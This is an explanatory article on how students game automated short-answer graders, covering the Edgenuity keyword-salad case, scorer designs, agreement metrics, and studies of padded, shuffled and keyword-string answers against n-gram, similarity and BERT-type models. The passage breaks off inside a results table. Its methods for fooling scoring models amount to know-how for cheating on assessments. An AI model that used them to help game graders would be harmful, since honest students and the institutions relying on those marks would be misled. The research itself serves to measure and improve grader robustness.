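# Gaming automated short-answer graders with keyword strings and fragments, and whether scoring models can detect it

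## How do machines score short answers, and what counts as gaming them?

Automated short-answer scoring uses computers to mark free-text answers, from a few words to a few sentences long, for content, not style. Schools and examining bodies use it to save markers' time and return results sooner. Haller, Aldea and colleagues (2022) describe the usual boundaries of the task in *Survey on Automated Short Answer Grading with Deep Learning*. The student writes around 50 words and seldom more than 100, and the question is closed enough to limit the range of correct answers. The answer also has to show the student's own knowledge, so passages copied from the supplied text do not qualify.

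Gaming means writing an answer to raise the machine's score without showing more of the knowledge or skill the question tests. A student might type a list of relevant words or paste the question back into the answer box. Students have done both in real coursework, and researchers have built thousands of such answers to test which scoring systems accept them.

### The Edgenuity case

At the start of the 2020 school year, Dana Simmons, a historian at the University of California, found her son in tears. He had scored 50 out of 100 on his first short-answer history homework on Edgenuity, a platform that sells online courses to schools. Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* reports that the mark arrived less than a second after he submitted his work, so Simmons realised that no teacher had read it. She looked at the correct answers the platform displayed afterwards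 and guessed that the software was searching for particular words. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* quotes her description of the new method: "Two full sentences, followed by a word salad of all possibly applicable keywords." Her son then scored 100% on every assignment.

*A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (2020), a post on the education blog Curmudgucation, quotes one of the boy's answers to a question about how Constantinople's location helped it grow rich. He wrote two sensible sentences about trade routes and the seas on either side of the city, then added "Profit Diversity Spain Gaul China India Africa".

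This worked because Edgenuity's software scored answers by keyword, according to the company's own help pages. On some questions, an answer with none of the expected keywords earned 0% and an answer with at least one earned 100%. On others, the mark rose with the number of keywords. The software checked for words on a list someone had written and used no model trained on marked answers. The case is therefore no evidence of how easily students can fool such a model, although much of the press coverage referred to artificial intelligence.

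The story is good evidence about students, but the Constantinople answer is a slightly awkward example because its two sentences answer the question and might have earned full marks alone. Other students gave clearer examples. Monica Chin of The Verge broke the story, and Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* reproduces long passages of her report. Two students at other schools told her that they often pasted the question into the answer field because they thought it probably contained the keywords. One of them got full credit "pretty much every time". A third had submitted batches of related words only when he was "completely clueless", and said this worked more often than not.

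Edgenuity replied that its scores were guidance for teachers, who could override them, but students said that teachers seldom appeared to. How much this matters depends on what the mark is used for, as Andreas Oranje of the Educational Testing Service, a large American test maker, said in *Automated test grading has moved way past Scantron bubble sheets* (Scott, 2020). He called an easily gamed system "obviously not a very good system", but held a practice tool to a lower standard than an exam that decides admissions.

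### Four kinds of scorer

A keyword rule is the simplest scorer. A person lists the words or patterns that a good answer should contain, and the software awards marks when it finds them. Such a rule is easy to inspect, but a student can satisfy it by guessing what is on the list. A student who gives the right explanation in unlisted words gets nothing.

Most research since the early 2010s has studied models that learn from marked answers. Usually, a developer collects a thousand or more answers to one question, has people mark them, and fits a model that predicts the mark from the text. The model works only for that question. Older models break each answer into n-grams, which are runs of neighbouring words or characters, and learn a weight for each. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, tested a typical older model, which used the 10,000 most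 frequent runs of two to five characters, the 10,000 most frequent runs of one to five words, and the length of the answer.

The character runs help the model handle misspellings. For example, "bambboo" contains "bam" and "amb", which also occur in "bamboo", so the model can connect the two. Later versions replace the n-gram counts with a neural network. Since about 2019, this has often been a fine-tuned transformer, a language model such as BERT that has already been trained on a large amount of general text and that the developer trains further on the marked answers.

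A similarity-based scorer keeps the marked answers and looks things up in them. The system of this kind that figures most in work on gaming is ACTA, which the National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States developed for exams taken by medical students. Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, describe its procedure:

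- A transformer turns the new answer into a list of numbers, arranged so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
- ACTA finds the human-marked answer whose list is closest.
- If the two are close enough to pass a set threshold, the new answer takes over that answer's mark, correct or incorrect.

A fine-tuned transformer can be part of a similarity-based scorer or of a model that predicts marks directly. To game ACTA, a student only needs to write something more similar to some correct answer than to any incorrect one.

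A general-purpose large language model (LLM) can grade without any marked answers. The user gives it the question, the student's answer and instructions, perhaps with a marking scheme or a few marked examples, and asks for a score. Small choices in the set-up can affect the results. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues tried giving GPT-4 the question alone, sample correct answers alone, or both, and got the best overall results with the question alone.

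### The ASAP-SAS answers

Many experiments on gaming use one public dataset, ASAP-SAS, which the Hewlett Foundation sponsored in the early 2010s for a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. It holds answers by American schoolchildren to ten questions in science and reading, 17,207 for training models and 5,224 for testing. Two people marked each answer, on a scale of 0 to 2 or 0 to 3 depending on the question. *ALICE* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) still counts it among the two most widely used datasets in the field.

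Its answers are long for "short" answers, averaging 40 to 50 words, with the longest at 325. Some of the questions rest on a reading passage of a page or two, which gives students plenty of text to copy. One asks how pandas in China are similar to koalas in Australia, and how both differ from pythons. On the medical exam that ACTA marks, by contrast, the question describes a patient and asks for the most likely diagnosis, and "Guillain-Barré syndrome" is a complete and correct answer. A result from one setting may not hold in the other, partly because the same string of words can be a legitimate answer in one and worthless in the other.

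### What counts as gaming

Ding and colleagues introduce the problem with a simpler question, "What is the favorite food of pandas?" The expected answer is that pandas eat bamboo, but "bamboo" on its own is equally good. Although it is a fragment with no subject or verb, any teacher would accept it because it gives all the information needed.

A student who answers "Banana bamboo carrots grass" is listing rival answers in the hope that one of them is right. One of them is, but nothing in the answer shows that the student knows which. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues built similar lists for the medical exam by joining a correct diagnosis to plausible wrong ones. Under the exam's guidelines, such answers are incorrect.

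A shuffled answer is a real answer with its words in random order, such as "Bamboo Pandas eat like to." Ding and colleagues hold that a scorer should reject shuffled answers because word order is part of what an answer means. This seems harsh for a five-word answer, since a patient reader can put the sentence back together and hardly any other sentence would fit. It is much easier to defend for a 45-word answer about pandas, koalas and pythons, because a reader can no longer tell which animal eats what or which pair is alike. Shuffled answers are therefore a fairer test when the originals are long, as most ASAP-SAS answers are.

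A keyword string is a list of relevant words that does not state an answer. Ding and colleagues generated theirs by collecting all the nouns from the source material and the students' answers, then picking from them at random, choosing more common nouns more often. One string for the pandas and koalas question begins "panda eat bamboo koala eucalyptus python". They used only nouns to avoid accidentally producing something comprehensible that a human marker might have accepted.

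Text copied from the question is the hardest to classify by reading it. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues built answers from the patient description, using a continuous run of words, scattered words, or only the medical terms. They also submitted a ChatGPT summary of the description as an answer. None of these answers contains a diagnosis. But many honest students also begin by restating the question, because their teachers tell them to. The Ohio Department of Education's *Machine Scoring FAQs*, which cover the state's machine-scored writing tests, permit limited copying from the question or passage but generally require at least 30 percent of a response to be the student's own writing.

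A scorer can judge only the text, not the intention behind it, so an experimenter has to decide in advance to label every artificial answer wrong. This is usually safe, but in the medical study, three of the more than 15,000 simulated answers exactly matched real correct answers. The researchers kept the "wrong" labels as a tolerable error. The matches show that a fragment containing the right words can be a correct answer.

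The same difficulty appears in what Haller and colleagues ask of future systems. In their survey, they want graders to handle answers that are not full sentences and to "infer complete answers from fragments". A few lines later, they call it crucial to catch students who string together incoherent keywords instead of writing a complete answer. Both demands are reasonable, but together they require a scorer to accept valid fragments while rejecting keyword strings, and grammar does little to distinguish them. A check for a verb would reject "bamboo" and "Guillain-Barré syndrome" but accept "pandas eat carrots".

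The cases differ in how the answer relates to the question. A one-word answer can fill a one-word gap, but a list of nouns, however apt, can't explain how two animals are alike and a third differs, because the explanation is in the links between the nouns. To use this difference, a scorer would have to represent what the question asks for, and a model trained on the answers to one question may never see the question itself. A scorer that is too suspicious will penalize honest students who write in fragments.

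### Measuring agreement and measuring gaming

Four measures recur in this literature. One describes how a scorer does on honest answers and the others bear on bad or altered ones.

Quadratic weighted kappa compares the machine's marks with a human's. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size and corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = 1 − D(observed) / D(chance)

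D(observed) is the sum of the squared differences between the human's and the machine's marks on each answer. D(chance) is the expected sum if the machine's marks were randomly reassigned among the answers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a human marks ten answers on a scale of 0 to 2 and gives four 0s, two 1s and four 2s. The machine gives the same number of each mark but swaps a pair, scoring one 0 as 1 and one 1 as 0. D(observed) is 1 + 1 = 2, D(chance) is 16, and κ is 1 − 2/16 = 0.875. If the machine instead swaps a 0 with a 2, it still agrees with the human on eight answers, but D(observed) is 4 + 4 = 8 and κ falls to 0.5.

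Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, report an average kappa of 0.88 between human markers on ASAP-SAS. In their tests, a fine-tuned BERT reached 0.75, and a fine-tuned Llama model that also saw the marking scheme reached 0.78. GPT-4.1, given the marking scheme and ten marked examples per score level, reached 0.63. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, pooled 890 results on the same ten questions and also found that GPT-type models performed worse than BERT-type models. Sun and colleagues found that LLM graders given no examples generally performed worse than trained models on German school answers. The GPT-4 family is no longer the best available, so the gap may be smaller today.

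The adversarial rejection rate applies to a batch of deliberately bad answers:

adversarial rejection rate = bad answers scored zero / all bad answers submitted

If a scorer receives 50 keyword strings and gives 40 of them zero, seven one mark and three full marks, its rejection rate is 40/50, or 80%. The rate doesn't distinguish between one mark and full marks, so a low rate shows that some bad answers earn marks, but not how many.

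The false positive rate suits scorers that mark answers simply right or wrong:

false positive rate = wrong answers marked correct / all wrong answers

If ACTA received 200 wrong answers and passed 12 of them, its false positive rate would be 6%. When a scorer marks answers only right or wrong and every answer is a gaming attempt, this rate equals 100% minus the rejection rate. That need not hold on a longer scale, where the false positive rate depends on which marks count as correct. In the example of the 50 keyword strings, it is 6% if only full marks count and 20% if any mark does. Scorers sometimes pass honest wrong answers too, so the rate for gaming answers is most informative beside the rate for honest mistakes. In work on filters, "false positive" usually has a different meaning, an honest student whom the filter has flagged.

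Score gain suits students like Simmons's son, who write a real answer and then add to it. The experimenter takes a set of real answers, applies the same change to each, and scores them before and after:

score gain = average score of the changed answers − average score of the originals

*Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), a patent held by the Educational Testing Service, describes a measure called "score lift", the rise in the average score after answers are altered. If four answers score 0, 1, 1 and 2, and then score 1, 1, 2 and 2 once an experimenter appends ten words from the question to each, the average rises from 1.0 to 1.5, a lift of half a mark. Half a mark is worth more on a scale of 0 to 2 than on one of 0 to 3, and the average doesn't show whether only the weak answers gained. The software can also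 combine changes, such as repeating an answer three times and adding ten words from the question, to find the combination that raises scores the most.

Developers usually judge a scorer by its agreement with human markers, according to the same patent. Agreement is a poor guide to gaming because kappa, which measures it, is calculated only from the answers in the test set. If nobody in the test set was gaming, kappa would be the same whether the scorer rejected every keyword string or accepted them all.

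A few gaming answers in a test set would barely change a scorer's kappa. If a right-or-wrong scorer marks 1,000 honest answers, half of them right, and makes 50 mistakes in each direction, its kappa is 0.80. If the test set also includes ten keyword strings and the scorer accepts them all, its rejection rate for those strings is zero, but its kappa falls only to 0.78, a drop few developers would notice. Students, however, can change what they write once they learn that a machine is marking, so the share of gaming answers in actual use may be very different from the share in the test set.

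Ding and colleagues tested a neural network and an n-gram model for both agreement with human markers and the ability to reject bad answers. The neural network agreed better with the markers, with a kappa of 0.77 against 0.67. But it rejected about 53% of 25,000 artificial bad answers on average, while the n-gram model rejected about 77%. Those averages include strings of random letters that no student would bother to submit, so they don't measure how often gaming would succeed. They do show that a scorer with a better kappa can also accept more bad answers.

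## Why can a model that agrees with human markers accept a list of keywords?

A model trained on marked answers learns whatever features of the text predict the marks. Students who understand a question tend to use certain words, and they nearly always put those words into sentences. A model can therefore agree closely with human markers by relying on those words without checking whether they form sentences.

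### Keywords predict human marks

Süzen, Gorban and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Short Answer Grading and Feedback Using Text Mining Methods*, measured how closely marks follow vocabulary. Their main example is a question from an introductory computer science course, "What is the role of a prototype program in problem solving?" The model answer is "To simulate the behaviour of portions of the desired software product". The researchers dropped words like "the" and "of", which left six: simulate, behaviour, portion, desire, software and product. They counted how many of the six were missing from each of 29 students' answers.

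Two teachers marked the answers from 0 to 5. The number of the six words missing from an answer correlated with their marks at −0.81 and −0.83, about as strongly as the teachers' marks correlated with each other (0.82). Nine students used all six words, and eight of them got full marks from both teachers. Twelve used none and mostly got 2, although one teacher gave one of them a 5.

Süzen and colleagues concluded that the number of correct words "has more influence on marks than semantics or order of words". Their data don't fully support this, because they never varied or measured word order. One student had reproduced the model answer almost word for word, and the others who used all six words had probably learned the same sentence. Since the right words came in the right order, the correlation can't show whether the teachers were rewarding the words or their order. The number of correct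 words also predicted marks much less well on two of the three other questions they tried.

Higgins, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?*, ran a larger and more direct test on the ten ASAP-SAS questions. They trained models on different kinds of information about each answer and compared the average weighted kappa:

| Information in the model | Average kappa |
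|---|---|
| Words, word stems and runs of characters | 0.745 |
| The same, plus topics, length and counts of grammatical errors | 0.752 |
| All of the above, plus runs of neighbouring words | 0.749 |
| Everything, including grammatical relations between words | 0.758 |

Adding all the features that reflect word order or sentence structure raised kappa only from 0.752 to 0.758, and adding just runs of neighbouring words slightly lowered it. A developer who judges models by kappa alone therefore has little reason to include these features. Higgins and colleagues still recommended them, arguing that students are less likely to study only vocabulary if that isn't enough to score well. They also warned that answers with the right surface features and no understanding behind them are "exactly what is to be expected" once test-takers start looking for easy marks.

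Words are a weaker guide when the model has only one reference answer for comparison. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, studied 996 answers from SciEntsBank, a public set of marked science answers. They measured how often a method would score a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would achieve 50%, word overlap with the reference answer achieved 74%, and three large language models achieved 87% to 91%. They point out that an answer can share the reference answer's words and still reverse cause and effect.

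### Some models discard word order

A toy scorer shows what happens when a model considers only words. Suppose it marks answers to "What is the favorite food of pandas?" by adding up a weight for each word, and passes any answer that totals 1.5 or more. The weights are invented:

- bamboo 2.0, eat 0.5, pandas 0.3, like 0.1, to 0.1
- grass −0.6, carrots −0.8
- every other word 0

"Grass" and "carrots" have negative weights because students in the training data who gave those answers got no marks. "Banana" has a weight of zero because no student mentioned it.

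"Pandas like to eat bamboo" scores 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 2.0 = 3.0. The shuffled answer "Bamboo Pandas eat like to" contains the same five words, so it also scores 3.0. Changing the weights would not give the two answers different scores, because word order does not affect the sum.

The model can also give weights to pairs of neighbouring words. These weights are invented too: "eat bamboo" 1.0, "pandas eat" 0.6, "pandas like" 0.2, "to eat" 0.2, "like to" 0.1, and every other pair 0.

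| Answer | Words only | Words and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pandas like to eat bamboo | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Bamboo Pandas eat like to | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Bamboo | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Banana bamboo mango | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Banana bamboo carrots grass | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The sentence now scores higher than its shuffled version, but both still pass. The shuffled answer keeps all the credit for its words and loses only part of the bonus for word pairs. Raising the pass mark to 4 would reject it, but would also reject the correct answer "Bamboo". In practice, training with pairs would also change the single-word weights, and might move some credit from words to pairs. That would lower the scores of both the shuffled answer and the one-word answer.

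The scorer rejects the list of rival answers that includes carrots and grass because earlier students had given those wrong answers. Earlier students hadn't answered banana or mango, so it accepts the other list, which includes them.

Many neural models replace each word with a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. A model that then averages these vectors also loses the word order. For example, if "pandas" had the vector (3, 0), "eat" (0, 3) and "bamboo" (3, 6), the average would be (2, 3) in any order. This holds for static vectors, which stay the same wherever a word appears. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) notes that shuffling a text leaves its set of static vectors unchanged. Models such as BERT, however, give a word different vectors in different contexts.

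The neural network that Ding and colleagues tested processes words in sequence. It produces a list of numbers at each word, which depends partly on the words around it, and then combines these lists by max pooling. For each place in the list, max pooling keeps only the highest value from anywhere in the answer. Suppose one of the numbers is usually high at "bamboo" in correct answers. Its values across "Banana bamboo carrots grass" might be 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The pooled value is 0.8, whereas the low values at the other words would bring an average down to 0.3. Extra words can lower the pooled value only by changing the number at "bamboo".

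One strong match can therefore be enough for a high score, unless "carrots" also changes other numbers in the list in ways that lower the score. Ding and colleagues didn't test how much of their network's weakness came from max pooling, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### Tolerance of misspelling opens a gap

A content scorer is supposed to overlook students' spelling mistakes. It can do this by using runs of characters, because "bambboo" shares several of them with "bamboo". This method works well on honest answers. Ding and colleagues cite earlier research in which adding spelling errors, up to 50% in each answer, made no significant difference to scoring performance.

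A model that gives credit for pieces of words will also give it when the pieces don't form words. Ding and colleagues' n-gram model gave the random string "nswvtnvakgxpm" full marks on one of the chemistry questions. In the random strings that scored highest on this question, they found that the letter pairs "ns", "nv" and "kg" mattered most. The model probably gave weight to the first two because they appear in words such as "constant" and "investigation". The third is the abbreviation for kilogram, which is important in its own right.

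Each pair is a reasonable clue in a real answer because "nv", for example, seldom appears outside a relevant word. A random string can contain several of these pairs by chance. It may also contain pairs such as "wv" and "gx", which are so rare in English that a model has little evidence for lowering the score when they appear.

Students are unlikely to submit a string like this, but the same arithmetic favours keyword strings. A list of the right nouns contains most of the character runs that distinguish a good answer, and it also earns credit for each whole word. A developer could stop the model from using character runs, but students who misspell a word, as in "bambboo", would then lose marks. Ding and colleagues warn that this trade-off could discriminate against some groups of students.

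Errors in the data may add to the problem. In 2014, Higgins and colleagues noted that answers to the tenth ASAP-SAS question contain stray spaces, apparently inserted at random when someone prepared the files, which often split words in two. Ding and colleagues' neural network was most lenient towards random characters on this same question. Ding and colleagues don't connect the two facts, but a model trained on broken words is less likely to learn to mark them down.

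### Training data contain almost no nonsense

Students wrote the ASAP-SAS answers for school tests, and people marked them. The students had no particular reason to submit lists of nouns, so answers that earned zero were more likely to be confused, off the point or too thin. A model trained on these answers can learn that an answer without the keywords earns zero, but not that keywords without a sentence also earn zero, because the data contain few or no examples of that.

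The training data don't determine whether the toy scorer accepts the shuffled answer. That answer contains the pair "bamboo pandas", which never occurs in training and has a weight of zero. Changing that weight to −5 lowers the shuffled answer's score from 3.7 to −1.3, so it fails. The marks for all the training answers stay the same, and so does the scorer's kappa on any test set without that pair. Common training methods favour small weights, so they would leave this one at zero and the shuffled answer would pass.

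The same applies to larger models, which can fit the same data in far more ways. They mark a keyword string by extrapolating from answers of a different kind. Because keywords went with high marks in training, the string's mark is likely to be too high.

Some of the training data may even lead a model to reward fragments. Higgins and colleagues noticed that a few very short, seemingly unfinished ASAP-SAS answers had received very high scores from both markers. They suspected that the files had cut off the rest of each answer. If so, a model trained on them learns to match fragments with scores that the markers gave to the full answers.

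### A list can lie close to the right answer

A similarity-based scorer, such as the one for medical exams, turns each answer into one vector and has no weights for individual words. It compares these vectors, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, argue that this design tends to treat a sentence as a bag of words. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get very similar vectors. They draw on an earlier geometric analysis of models that match images with text. If a text has to stay close to each of the things it mentions, its vector will be roughly the sum of theirs, scaled to a standard length:

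v(A, B) ≈ (v(A) + v(B)) / |v(A) + v(B)|

If a student lists *n* unrelated answers, whose vectors are at right angles to one another, the formula gives a cosine of 1/√*n* between the list and each answer. That is 0.71 for two answers, 0.58 for three and 0.50 for four. Real answers to the same question have more in common, so the actual cosines would be higher.

A list that mixes right and wrong answers is about equally similar to each of them, so its mark depends on which ones previous students gave. If the student adds a wrong answer that nobody gave before, the nearest marked answer may well be the correct one. A strict similarity threshold would leave long lists without a match, but it might also exclude honest answers with unusual wording.

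Models trained specifically to compare sentences have shown the same weakness. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested models that rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. When they shuffled the words of one sentence in each pair, the rank correlation between the models' ratings and the correct ones fell only from 0.90 to 0.88.

Ralev and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training four models to separate sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning. This only partly worked, and it made three of the models 8% to 9% worse at finding relevant documents and the fourth 40% worse. A scorer for one exam handles a much narrower range of topics than a search engine, so the same training might harm it less.

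### Do transformers escape?

BERT and other transformers receive each word's position along with the word, so they have the information to tell a sentence from a shuffled version of it. In 2020 and 2021, three research groups tested whether such models used that information. None of the studies involved grading, and the models are now old, but they belong to the same family as many fine-tuned scorers.

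Pham and colleagues tested BERT and two of its variants, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which they had trained on tasks from GLUE, then a standard benchmark of language understanding. For each task with a yes-or-no answer, they kept only examples that the model got right, half "yes" and half "no". They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. A model that needed word order should have dropped from 100% correct to about 50%. Accuracy stayed between 76% and 89% on five tasks, which involved judging sentiment, paraphrase and whether one text answers or follows from another, but fell to 51% on the sixth, which involved judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

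The grammar result matters most for scoring because it shows that these models could use word order when the task required it. They mostly did not need word order for the other five tasks.

Pham and colleagues also found one of the shortcuts in a RoBERTa model trained to judge whether a passage answers a question. Of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that link words to other words, 15 paired similar words in the two texts, whatever their order. Disabling these 15 cut accuracy from 100% to 76%, while disabling 15 at random cut it only to 97%. A grader that compares a student's answer with a reference answer could learn the same shortcut, although the study didn't test one.

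Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, shuffled sentences so that no two neighbouring words stayed together. Human readers judged 94% of the shuffled sentences meaningless. Across five datasets, RoBERTa still made the same prediction as it had for the original text on 79% to 88% of examples, where chance would give 33% or 50%. It gave its predictions on shuffled and otherwise scrambled text an average probability of at least 92%. Larger versions did no better.

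In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained models only on shuffled sentences and tested them on normal ones. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, such a model reached about 97% of the usual accuracy. A high score on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model uses word order, and the same is true of a high kappa for a scorer.

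*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) studied the same task with 100 shuffles of each example. For examples it had originally labelled correctly, RoBERTa also labelled 71% of the shuffles correctly. A pure bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, would have scored 100%, and an older neural network scored 84%, so RoBERTa, a transformer, was more sensitive to order than its predecessor. The paper's headline figure is that 98.7% of examples had at least one shuffle that RoBERTa labelled correctly, but this is less informative because a model guessing among three labels would almost always be right at least once in 100 tries.

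Sinha and colleagues tested two human experts on shuffled examples, using only shuffles that RoBERTa had got right. The experts did worse than RoBERTa, with 58% and 38% correct, but the comparison was bound to favour the model because of how the examples were chosen.

These results carry over to grading only in part. The tests rewarded a model for giving a shuffled sentence its original label, and a capable reader might do so by mentally restoring the word order. For a scorer that is supposed to reject shuffled answers, restoring the order is as much of a problem as ignoring it. Shuffled sentences also keep their verbs and small connecting words, which a list of nouns lacks, so a model might treat the two differently. The closest evidence from marking is about essays. *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) found that even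 a BERT-based scorer behaved like a bag-of-words model.

The models in the original tests also had no label for meaningless sentences. Gupta and colleagues added an "invalid" label and trained RoBERTa on examples of it. The model then recognised at least 95% of scrambled inputs on every dataset, while its accuracy on normal sentences stayed within two percentage points of the original. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo, 2023) also found that training models to label shuffled text as invalid made them significantly more sensitive to word order. This suggests that the weakness came more from the shortage of nonsense in the training data than from the design of transformers.

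More recent work has mostly refined these findings. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) reports that some tasks are much more sensitive to shuffling than others, and examines why sensitivity also varies between sentences. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) extends the tests to multilingual BERT-type models in five languages. It also cites earlier findings that models pretrained on shuffled text can still perform well, and that shuffling the input makes it harder for an ordinary pretrained model to predict a missing word. Both can be true if a model learns word order in pretraining but makes little use of it on tasks that don't need it.

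Large language models may have a different problem. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested them on scrambled versions of fixed expressions, which have only one conventional order. The models often explained the meaning correctly but failed to restore the exact order. A grader built on such a model might likewise work out what a shuffled answer was meant to say and give the student credit for it.

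## How much credit do keyword strings and shuffled answers get from models trained on one question?

Researchers have tested models trained on the ASAP-SAS questions by imitating students who pad a partial answer to get more marks and students who have no answer at all. Dana Simmons's son was the first kind of student when he added keywords to his two sentences. The researchers measured score gain for the padded answers and the adversarial rejection rate for the answers with no real content. Both vary greatly from one question to the next.

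### Padding a real answer

Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, argued that examining bodies should assess the risk of gaming before they use a scorer. They demonstrated their method on scorers from the ASAP-SAS competition. This was practical because competitors had to release their code to get a share of the $100,000 prize fund.

The Educational Testing Service patent by Higgins and colleagues, which lists both researchers among its inventors, gives results from an experiment of the same kind. It covers three scoring engines, labelled JZ, LT and XC. The initials match those of Jure Zbontar, Luis Tandalla and Xavier Conort, who took the top three places among 256 teams. The inventors took real answers to each of the ten questions and changed them in three ways:

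- They repeated the whole answer once or twice more.
- They added 15 or 30 words from the question.
- They added between 5 and 30 "academic" words, of the sort that might suggest an advanced vocabulary.

They tried every combination, producing 53 altered versions of each answer, and reported the most successful combination for each engine and question. On questions 4, 8, 9 and 10, the best combination raised JZ's average score by more than one mark. Human markers scored all four questions from 0 to 2, so the gain was more than half the scale.

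That is almost too large to be possible. An average can rise by more than one mark on this scale only if it starts below 1 or the engine gives some padded answers more than the maximum. The patent gives no starting averages and doesn't mention a cap on the scores. Choosing the best of 53 combinations also makes the strategy look more effective than it would be in an exam, where a student can't try them all.

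Single changes had much smaller effects. Adding two more copies of the answer raised JZ's scores by an average of 0.18 marks, and the other two engines' scores by less. Adding words from the question raised scores on all three engines, again most on JZ.

The competition results did not suggest that JZ was the weakest. Higgins and colleagues' study of word choice lists the three prizewinners' final kappas, which range only from 0.737 to 0.747, with Zbontar's in the middle. According to the study, Zbontar's engine used only words and character runs, Tandalla had written patterns by hand for many of the key ideas, and Conort's engine also measured how well formed the text was. A hand-written pattern is either present or absent, so repeating an answer can't satisfy it twice, and a check on form might penalise a string of loose words. Both explanations fit the results, but the patent doesn't test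 either.

### 25,000 answers with nothing in them

Ding and colleagues studied the case where a student has no answer. They generated artificial answers with 25 methods, 1,000 from each. Some methods draw on the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of general American English, and others on student answers from ASAP-SAS.

| Type of answer | Methods | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|
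| Random characters | 1 | Drew letters and spaces with equal probability |
| Random words | 1 | Drew words with equal probability from the Brown Corpus vocabulary |
| Character n-grams | 10 | Drew runs of one to five characters by frequency, from the Brown Corpus or students' answers |
| Word n-grams | 10 | Did the same with runs of one to five words |
| Noun lists | 1 | Drew nouns by frequency from the source material and students' answers |
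| Shuffled answers | 1 | Put the words of correct student answers in random order |
| GPT-2 text | 1 | Had GPT-2, an early language model, continue from the first 5% of a student's answer |

The GPT-2 text simulates the answer of a student who searches the web for words from the question and copies the results. The sentences are fluent but mostly irrelevant; one passage about pandas begins "which is the same as eating a human".

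The n-gram methods draw each n-gram independently of the one before. Ding and colleagues first tried a generator that chose each word based on the previous ones, but it produced too many correct answers.

The neural network did worse than the n-gram model on every type of artificial answer, rejecting an average of 53% against 77%, although its scores on real answers agreed better with those of human markers.

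Those averages give each method equal weight, and 17 of the 25 methods produce strings of characters or words from unrelated text. The other eight are closer to what a student might submit: noun lists, shuffled answers, GPT-2 text and five kinds of word n-gram from students' answers.

Artificial answers did better the more they had in common with real ones. Both scorers accepted text built from students' answers more often than text built from the Brown Corpus. They also accepted character strings more often when the runs in them were longer, probably because a run of five characters often contains a whole word.

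Shuffled answers, which keep every word of a correct answer, succeeded most often against the n-gram model. Ding and colleagues report that a scorer accepted up to 60% of them as at least partly correct.

The *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025), which covers more recent answer-rating systems, also found that shuffling lowered ratings a fair amount but left them well above zero.

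### Ten questions, ten scorers

Each of these models is trained on a single question, so a test on ten questions tests ten separate models. Ding and colleagues' n-gram model did worst on question 2, a chemistry question, and the neural network did worst on question 10, a physics question. In both cases, the model gave marks to more than 90% of the answers made of random characters.

This is partly because strings such as "nswvtnvakgxpm" happen to resemble useful words. Another likely reason is the mark a model gives to text that contains none of the features it uses for scoring. A simple scorer starts from a fixed value and adds a weight for each feature it finds. If the starting value is 1.2 on a scale of 0 to 3, text with none of those features scores 1.2, which rounds to one mark. If the starting value is 0.3, the same text gets zero.

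Training tends to set the starting value higher on a question where few students scored zero. A model that chooses between marks, as Ding and colleagues' n-gram model did, doesn't round a total this way, but it still has to choose a mark for text it has never seen.

The best evidence comes from Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems*. They trained the same type of model on six different sets of answers to the same question.

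### One question, six sets of training answers

Laarmann-Quante and colleagues used questions 1, 2 and 10. Question 2 describes an experiment on how far four types of plastic stretch, and asks students to draw a conclusion and suggest two improvements. The researchers had the original answers from American students, around 2,000 for each question, and a random sample of 300 of them. They also had sets of roughly 200 to 400 answers that paid online workers had written in English, German, French and Spanish.

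For each set and question, they trained an n-gram model with the same kinds of features that Ding and colleagues used. They then generated 468,000 artificial answers. The table gives rejection rates on question 2, and its last row gives the kappa for real answers.

| Artificial answer | All students | 300 students | English workers | German | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns from the question | 100% | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
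| Single words from unrelated text | 100% | 0% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| Single words from the question | 76% | 15% | 96% | 33% | 40% | 25% |
| Single words from real answers | 43% | 4% | 68% | 42% | 67% | 62% |
| Five-word runs from real answers | 22% | 4% | 59% | 34% | 52% | 44% |
| *Kappa on real answers* | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

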